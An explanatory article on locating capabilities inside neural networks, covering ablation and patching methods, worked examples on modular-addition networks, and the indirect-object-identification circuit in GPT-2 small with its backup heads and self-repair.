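# At what granularity capabilities can be located inside neural networks

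## What it means to locate a capability in part of a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training on examples. No programmer decides which part of the network will provide a particular ability, so researchers have to search for it after training. In this literature, a capability is something a network can do, defined by a set of test inputs and a score. For example, the ability to add two-digit numbers could be defined by a thousand sums and the share the network gets right. Locating a capability means finding the part of the network on which that score depends. This search belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it.

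Whether a capability can be located in part of a network depends on the size of the part. The whole network trivially contains all of its capabilities, and one weight out of several billion almost never carries one by itself. Between these extremes, the same capability can look concentrated or scattered, depending on the units used to describe the network. Suppose a network marks the numbers in a text by raising the activity of fifty neurons together. The mark is spread across fifty neurons but lies along one direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and both descriptions are correct.

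In real models, too, the result depends on the granularity of the search, meaning the size of the units examined. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five language models for the parts behind six tasks, first among large components and then among single neurons. The large components recurred from one example of a task to the next, but they were mostly the same for every task. The neurons behind a task mattered far more to that task than to the others, but few of them recurred across its examples.

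### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position. The vector starts as a code for the token. Every part of the network then takes the current vector as input and adds something to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

The adding happens in layers, and each layer has two stages. First a set of attention heads moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up material from the noun that "it" refers to. Then an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately; *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes its job as combining and enriching information locally. If $x$ is the vector that enters a layer, $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the outputs of its heads and $m$ is the function that its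 MLP block computes, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$x' = x + h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n, \qquad x'' = x' + m(x')$$

and $x''$ goes on to the next layer. The output of a head in layer 3 is still a term in the sum at layer 30. Any component can therefore influence any later one, however many layers lie between them. "Component" here means a head or an MLP block.

An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to represent one concept. It need not correspond to a single neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a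 second network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

The table below gives the numbers for one example, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The first four rows follow from the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The fifth comes from *Llama Scope* (2024), for which He, Shu and colleagues trained 256 sparse autoencoders on this one model.

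| Unit | Number in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Layer | 32 |
| MLP block | 32 (one per layer) |
| Attention head | 1,024 (32 per layer) |
| Neuron | 458,752 (14,336 per MLP block) |
| Learned feature | 32,768 or 131,072 at each site in each layer |

Meta's engineers fixed the number of heads and neurons when they designed the model, but He and colleagues chose the number of features, and they chose two different numbers. So we can't say how many features a capability uses until we've chosen a dictionary. A percentage also needs a stated unit, because ten per cent of this model's components is about 106 parts, while ten per cent of its neurons is about 46,000.

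### Switching a unit off

The simplest way to find out whether a unit matters is ablation, which means switching the unit off, running the test again and comparing the scores. Later parts of the network still take the unit's output as input, so another value has to replace it. Three replacements are common: zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the unit's output on another input, drawn at random. The last two are easy to confuse. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts one average value, whereas resample ablation inserts many real values in turn and averages their effects.

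Zero is the simplest replacement value for an ablated activation, and the most arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a mechanical reason to distrust zero as well. All components share one stream, so zeroing a component unrelated to the task can still push later, relevant components outside their usual range. Because zero ablation was the harsher test in the paper's experiments, a stripped-down model had to keep more components to perform well than it did under mean ablation, which raised the count of "necessary" components.

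Setting units to their mean activation can do more damage than setting them to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that using the mean did significantly more damage in image-recognition networks.

Mean and resample ablation also differ from zero ablation in that they delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes explicit. If every test prompt is a sum, then a head whose output amounts to "a number comes next" still makes that contribution after it is ablated. This helps to isolate the arithmetic, but it hides part of what the model needs in order to answer.

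*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage that replacing a unit's value can do. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the inserted value itself does by making the rest of the network treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike any input from training. To get as close as possible to pure deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant that hurts performance least. Any constant removes all of the unit's information about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, with a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling, so most of the damage these usual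 methods had measured there was spoofing.

Researchers still use zero ablation. Li and Subramani relied on it in 2026, but they rightly checked their results by repeating the experiments with mean ablation, and they reached the same conclusions.

### Copying activations from one run into another

Ablation tests whether a unit matters for anything in the prompt. Activation patching is a narrower test because it changes one chosen fact and keeps the rest the same. Heimersheim and Nanda explain patching with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

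1. Run the model on a second prompt that differs in the one respect of interest, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activation of one unit with the saved one.
3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The usual measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two words.
4. Repeat for every unit under study.

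A patching result always concerns the difference between two prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask where a landmark is, so units that deal only with the language or the type of question have nearly the same activations in both runs, and copying them changes little. To find the units that handle language, one would patch from an Italian version of the first prompt instead.

The copying can go in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. The two methods can identify different units. Suppose a unit C fires only if both A and B do. Noising either one stops C from firing, so noising identifies both, but denoising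 A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C instead fires when at least one of them does, noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact, while denoising either one restores C.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general scheme with three kinds of connection: AND gates, OR gates and "adders", where each input contributes its own share to a sum. Noising recovers all the AND gates and adders, while denoising recovers all the OR gates and adders. Most automated methods use only noising, so they tend to miss alternatives that can replace one another. Running both and comparing the results separates the three kinds. Current tools support both methods. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses noising by default to test which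 parts must stay intact, and denoising to test which parts can flip the verdict on their own.

Denoising can show that a result passes through a component without showing that the component could produce that result on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already includes the head's effect.

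Patching every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B would take 458,752 runs for a single prompt. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of all units at once. It multiplies the difference between each unit's corrupted and clean activations by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as that activation changes. One of the two methods that Li and Subramani used is a refined version that averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. The estimate takes little compute, but it is weakest where more than one route can produce the answer. If one route already suffices, a small change in another barely changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero and the method misses the second route. Chen and colleagues conclude that linear estimates of this kind, in the noising direction, detect no part of an OR gate.

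### Activations that the network never produces

All of these interventions set values inside the network, and may put it in a state it could not have reached on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a point they never occupy.

Copying real values doesn't remove the problem, because those values may never occur together naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for natural points that form a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, the same thing happens for any shape except a box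 whose sides run parallel to the axes. They also measured three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the weights of the next layer cancel the difference, nothing downstream changes. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small example of a harmful one. Three hidden units feed a score, and the network outputs "class A" when the score is above zero. Natural examples of class A activate the first unit or the second, while the third is inactive on every natural input of either class. To test whether the average difference between the two classes' activations carries the class, the experimenter adds it to the activation of a class B example. The answer flips to A with a score of 0.5, which looks like a success, but the entire score comes from the third unit.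 When the patched activation is moved back among the natural activations of class A, the answer no longer flips.

A drop in performance after an ablation may come from the inserted value, and a patch may succeed through a route that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from natural ones. They also recommend repeating the intervention in several contexts, since a patch that looks harmless in one can change the answer in another. They present a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones, but concede that this reduces the risk of using a hidden route and does not eliminate it.

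### Four criteria and three claims

Researchers usually report their findings as circuits, which are small sets of units and their connections that they think produce one behaviour. Four properties can support such a claim, and a circuit can have some of them without the others.

A set of units is necessary if the capability fails without it. Since the removal of any large enough set will do some harm, Li and Subramani compare it with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks:

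$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact, 75% without the random set, and 30% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then (75 − 30)/90, or 0.5. If the random set were not used as a control, the figure would be (90 − 30)/90, and the circuit would seem to account for two thirds of the capability.

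To test sufficiency, researchers instead remove everything except the circuit and check whether the capability survives. A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs only one branch of each OR gate, so a researcher who prunes for size will discard the other branches and the remaining circuit will still pass.

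Specificity means that removing the units harms this capability much more than others. Li and Subramani measured the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, then subtracted the average accuracy it loses when other tasks' circuits are removed. With one method of choosing the units, the difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits of heads and blocks and 29.4 points for circuits of neurons. Consistency means that the same units recur across examples. Li and Subramani found the most important tenth of the units on each example, kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples, and measured how much of each example's own circuit this shared set covered. The median was 88.6% for heads and blocks and 3.9% for neurons.

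Even a circuit that passed all four tests would support only one of three claims about where a capability is. The weakest claim is that information can be read from a place, meaning that a simple classifier, called a probe, can be trained to predict the fact in question from the activations there. This leaves open whether the network uses the information. The second claim is that behaviour depends on the place, which only an intervention can show. The third is that changing the weights there can edit one behaviour without affecting others. The second claim can hold without the third. Mueller cites earlier evidence, as do Li and Subramani, that the places identified by patching are often not the best ones to edit.

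### Two heads and one answer

An invented case with two attention heads is enough to make most of these distinctions bite. Let $A$ be 1 when the first head is on and 0 when it is off, and let $B$ be the same for the second. The network computes the score

$$s = 3A + 3B - 2$$

and its answer is right if $s$ is above zero. With both heads on, the score is 4. With one off it is 1, and with both off it is −2.

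Whether the capability depends on head A varies with the measure used. Removing A doesn't affect accuracy, since the answer is still right, but it reduces the margin, the distance of the score from zero, from 4 to 1. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the two heads form an OR gate when measured by accuracy and an adder when measured by score. Either head alone is sufficient for a right answer, so neither is necessary, but at least one must be present.

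The type of ablation matters even here. If head A is on for every test prompt, its mean is 1, so mean ablation replaces 1 with 1 and has no effect. If A is on for half of the prompts, its mean is 0.5. Mean ablation then gives a score of 2.5 when B is on, which the unmodified network never produces because A is always either on or off.

Now change the design so that B switches on only when A is off.

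| Removed | Both heads normally on | B on only when A is off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, right | 1, right |
| Head A | 1, right | 1, right |
| Head B | 1, right | 1, right |
| Both heads | −2, wrong | −2, wrong |

In the second design, removing either A or B alone changes neither the accuracy nor the margin, so a researcher who tests one head at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant. Yet A supplies the answer on every normal run. One remedy is to remove A while holding B at zero, its value in the intact run. The score then drops to −2, which shows the dependence on A. A's measured contribution is therefore 3 points if B is held fixed and zero if B is allowed to react.

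Mueller borrows the names for these situations from philosophers of causation. If two stones hit a bottle together and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. If the first stone breaks the bottle and the second would have broken it had the first missed, the first preempts the second. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in language models but had not yet demonstrated full overdetermination in a large one. Parallel causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Chen and colleagues have since reported that the OR gates in their circuits typically join several backup paths for the same function. Real backups also tend to compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a compensation of about 70%, and at that rate removing A from the second design would leave a score of 0.1, which is just enough for a correct answer.

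Testing heads and blocks in pairs would catch both designs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,056 of these components, which form 557,040 pairs, and testing them all is feasible if the test is short. But its neurons form about 105 billion pairs, and backups may involve groups of more than two.

The example also shows that finding which heads a capability depends on is different from finding where an edit can remove it. Changing the constant in the formula from −2 to −7 makes the score with both heads on −1, which removes the capability without changing either head.

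A claim that locates a capability therefore has to state the unit, the number of units, how they were selected, the intervention, the measure and the test inputs. When Li and Subramani selected components for the same task by two different attribution methods, the two sets overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the sets for two different tasks under a single method overlapped by 0.56. For the first pair of heads, an adequate statement would be that, on these prompts, setting either head to zero leaves every answer right but lowers the margin from 4 to 1, and setting both to zero makes every answer wrong.

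## Modular addition: every neuron takes part, a few frequencies do the work

The example with two heads was easy to analyse because its formula was known from the start. For one kind of trained network, researchers have recovered the formula almost completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it does so. Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number. On a clock, three hours after 10 is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Modulo 113, 100 + 20 = 7.

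The network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it needed around 10,000 to get the test sums right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### Adding angles

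The network represents numbers as positions on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$, so adding 1 to $a$ moves it $k/113$ of a full turn. The computation has four steps.

1. The first weights turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$.
2. The heads and the MLP block multiply these and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the sum's angle:

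$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights compare that angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$, giving each candidate the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

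Wrapping round needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each step is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The candidates then score as follows.

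| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the 2, but with a lead of only 0.38 over its neighbours. All three together give a lead of 3.5. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives almost no lead. At frequency 14, for example, the number eight places away from the right answer scores 0.998. The same number scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. Nanda and colleagues' network used five "key frequencies" (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) out of a possible 56.

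### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. They measured the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. A perfect network has a loss of zero, and one that gives all 113 possible answers equal probability has a loss of about 4.7. The researchers identified ten directions in the activity of the 512 neurons, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency.

| What remains | Loss |
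|---|---|
| The intact network | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing the key frequencies made the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss significantly, but removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. So the key frequencies were necessary and sufficient. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had three or four key frequencies each, and these were also necessary and sufficient. The experiment can't test specificity because the network has no second capability to compare.

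Comparing ten directions with 512 neurons slightly exaggerates how small the set is. The neurons feed only 113 output scores, so at most 113 directions in their activity could matter in any network of this shape. Ten out of 113 is a fairer figure, and it is still small. A researcher who chooses directions after the fact might also find a compact set that means nothing. One result that makes this unlikely here is that a sum of the five cosines from step 3, with one fitted coefficient for each, explains 95% of the variation in the more than 1.4 million output scores across all inputs.

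The other result comes from tracking the network during training. Up to about pass 1,400, its performance on the training sums improved even with the key frequencies removed, so the memorised answers did not depend on them. From then until about pass 9,400, its scores on both training and test sums barely moved, but the loss without the key frequencies rose, which shows that the network was changing its method. Its ability to answer the training sums was first scattered across frequencies and later concentrated in five, so describing a network in frequencies doesn't make everything in it look compact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated such measures of hidden progress.

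### Counting neurons

There is little to find in larger units, since the network has only five components. Setting the attention heads to zero raises the loss to 24.3. Two of the heads help form the products, each at one frequency, and the other two mostly amplify the inputs.

Counted in neurons, the capability looks scattered. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single key frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity. Frequency 14 alone has 44 neurons. None of them computes the answer by itself, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show why. In a simplified version of a similar network, the contribution of one neuron to candidate $c$ is proportional to

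$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\phi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\phi)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the neuron's phase, its own offset on the circle. The first term in the square brackets is the right score. The other two are errors that depend on the phase. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly round the circle, so their errors cancel when the network adds them up, while the right scores accumulate. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Even with all frequencies present, false peaks remain at $2a$ and $2b$, but they are only half as high as the peak at the right answer.

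The number of neurons the capability needs depends on how it is measured. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and examined a layer of 256 neurons. After standard training, about 84 of these had almost no influence on the next layer. The effective number of neurons, based on how evenly they shared that influence, was 154. Removing 23 neurons, each chosen to do as much damage as possible, lowered accuracy to about 50%, yet about 65 well-chosen neurons could keep it above 90% on their own.

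These counts also depend on training. Sager and colleagues changed the training procedure so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size. The effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254, while the network still used the Fourier method (adding by sines and cosines) and accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. In wider layers of 2,048 neurons, the smallest set that pruning could find had 33 to 98 neurons after standard training and 138 to 229 after the modified training. A small circuit therefore doesn't prove that the task needs only a few neurons.

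The task doesn't determine the number of frequencies either. He, Wang and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 23 used all 11 possible frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found the same in networks with a single hidden layer and a fixed code for each number. When they let the network learn its own code, or added layers, it used far fewer frequencies, and the number grew only logarithmically with the modulus. They don't know why. So "a few frequencies" describes networks like the network Nanda and colleagues studied, which learned its own code.

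### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the method, like the frequencies, differs from network to network. They called the method described above "the Clock" and described an alternative, "the Pizza", in networks that add modulo 59.

The Pizza also places both inputs on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the line. This requires no multiplication of the inputs, only something like an absolute value, which an MLP block computes easily. The score of a candidate becomes

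$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the method can't tell sums apart when that distance is zero. On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre even though the sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is opposite at one frequency isn't opposite at another. A Pizza network had 32.8% accuracy when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

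That network's attention was fixed to treat all positions alike. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs, the method that networks tended to use changed sharply at a point that depended on their width.

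Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division between Clock and Pizza networks. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole, in 703 trained networks of each design. Networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention formed nearly the same shape, a flat disc like the set of midpoints in the Pizza. Even the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published formed this disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. This is strong evidence about the first stage of the computation, but two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently. The finding therefore doesn't by itself remove the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores, which depended heavily on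 the distance between the inputs in one network and much less in the other.

McCracken and colleagues look for agreement at a more abstract level, and compare all these networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Many numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and many leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. A frequency works like a blurred remainder. It favours a set of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and several such sets overlap at the answer. In transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves of this kind, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. Zhong and colleagues had found that only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, while the rest showed lines or stranger curves. McCracken and colleagues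 explained some of these exceptions by reproducing such curves and finding that each plot had one frequency on its horizontal axis and another on its vertical axis. When they plotted the same frequency on both axes, the circles reappeared.

Researchers can't tell from the shared template where to look in a new network. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), one network trained to add modulo 113 used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18. He, Wang and colleagues proved, for a simplified network, that the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. Researchers therefore can't reuse a list of important neurons or frequencies from one training run on the next, though the method carries over.

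### Why anyone could find the frequencies

A capability spread over many neurons can still have a compact description in other terms, as the modular addition networks show. That is no reason to expect one for any particular capability in a large model, and researchers had unusual help in finding this one. They knew exactly what the network had to compute, and they could run it on every possible input. Sines and cosines were also the obvious candidates, because mathematicians have long used them to describe anything that repeats in a cycle. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that an earlier theoretical analysis of these networks had to assume that sines and cosines were relevant. For related tasks, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, under idealised training, each neuron settles on one "irreducible representation",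 the counterpart of a frequency for any finite system of operations that can be combined and undone.

Nobody has such a formula for recognising a lie or a dangerous request, or can list all the inputs on which a large model might do so. The Fourier description has carried over to large models mainly on arithmetic tasks. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced most of the addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks trained on modular addition.

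Software that learns a description of the network could replace some of that work, but it builds in assumptions about what a good description looks like. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tested a learned dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, on a modular addition transformer and pushed it to tie each neuron mainly to one feature. Once the leading feature's share of a neuron passed 60%, the dictionary reconstructed the network's activity much less accurately, because each neuron carries a sine and a cosine, and the network needs both.

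## Completing a sentence with the right name: a circuit of attention heads and its backups

A few language tasks have an obvious procedure that a network might follow, although nobody has a formula for language like the one for modular addition. One such task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", and a program could find it by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice and printing the remaining name. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

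In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for this procedure in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. On average, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" was 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this difference to 26 heads. Other researchers were still trying out new methods on the same task in 2026.

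### The route from the names to the answer

At each position in a text, an attention head gives weights to that position and the earlier ones. It "attends" to the positions with the highest weights and copies information from them. Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" one position forward |
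| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Obtain the same information by way of "went" |
| Subject-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and keep the name movers off that name |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
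| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Mostly take effect once the name movers are off |

The signal that "John" is a repeat arises at the second "John". The subject-inhibition heads move this signal to the end of the sentence, where it stops the name movers from attending to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. Induction heads were already known from other work to continue repeated sequences by raising the score of "B" after "A B ... A". Here the model uses their output as a pointer to the first "John".

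The signal is mostly about a position and only partly about a name. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the four subject-inhibition heads from altered sentences and patched them into the original run. Some alterations changed the names but kept their order, while others swapped the order. Let $P$ be 1 if the signal points to the right position and −1 if it points to the other one. Let $T$ be 1 if it contains the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the opposite name. The results fit

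$$\text{margin} \approx 2.31P + 0.99T$$

with an average error of 7% of the original margin. When both parts of the signal were reversed, the margin was −3.16, so the model chose "John" almost as firmly as it had chosen "Mary".

### How path patching found the heads

Ordinary activation patching can't easily establish such a route. Changing an early head affects every later head that depends on it, and we can't tell from the final score which of them mattered. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, excluding effects that pass through other heads.

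1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save both sets of activations.
2. Run the original again with the sender's activation taken from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original values, recompute the MLP blocks, and save the input that now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original once more with this saved input at the receiver, let everything after it respond, and measure the margin.

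They worked backwards from the output. With the final scores as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching any of three heads lowered the margin sharply, and they called these name movers. Patching either of two others raised it, and they called these negative name movers. Next, they used the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine where a head attends, as the receiver and found the subject-inhibition heads. Further steps led back to the early layers.

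Wang and colleagues also checked whether the heads did what their names suggest. For the name movers, they computed what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, so the evidence for the early part of the circuit is weaker.

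The search covered only attention heads, and the MLP blocks stayed on throughout. Switching off any one block after the first barely affected performance, but switching off all of them made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads can't do it alone.

### Scoring the circuit

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by ablating every head outside it, replacing each activation with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. They treated each head at each token position as a separate unit. The circuit includes 18% of the model's heads, but only 1.1% of its head-and-position pairs.

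With everything else ablated, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin. This test, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, measures whether the circuit is sufficient. It turned out to be easy to pass, since a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

They therefore added a harder test, completeness. If the circuit $C$ contains everything in the model $M$ that matters, then removing the same heads $K$ from both should leave similar margins. With $F$ as the average margin, the quantity

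$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. There are too many choices to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search that built up $K$ one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. The circuit of 13 heads did about as badly under this search. Even by its discoverers' own standard, then, the best-known circuit in a language model is incomplete.

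Their account did predict a failure, though. If the model works by detecting repeats, then repeating the right name as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the right name, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

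### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they switched off all three name movers at once and the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads in the last layers had increased their contributions, and one of the negative name movers had even begun to push the output towards the right name. This is the same preemption as in the two-head example, but in a trained model. Only four of the eight "backups" closely resemble name movers, and the cut-off for including a head was arbitrary.

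Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so should favour networks with backup parts. *The Hydra Effect* ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. The researchers ablated one layer at a time as the model completed 1,209 factual statements.

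They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's score when everything else is held fixed. The total effect is the change in the score when the layer is ablated and later layers are allowed to change as a result. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer also removes an input that later layers may need. When a layer in the middle of the network was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score and lowered it less once that answer was weaker.

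These experiments used narrow tasks, and the Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They defined self-repair as a head's direct effect on the final score minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word but its removal lowers that score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed some repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one word to the next, so no simple rule such as "late heads recover 70%" fits the results. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

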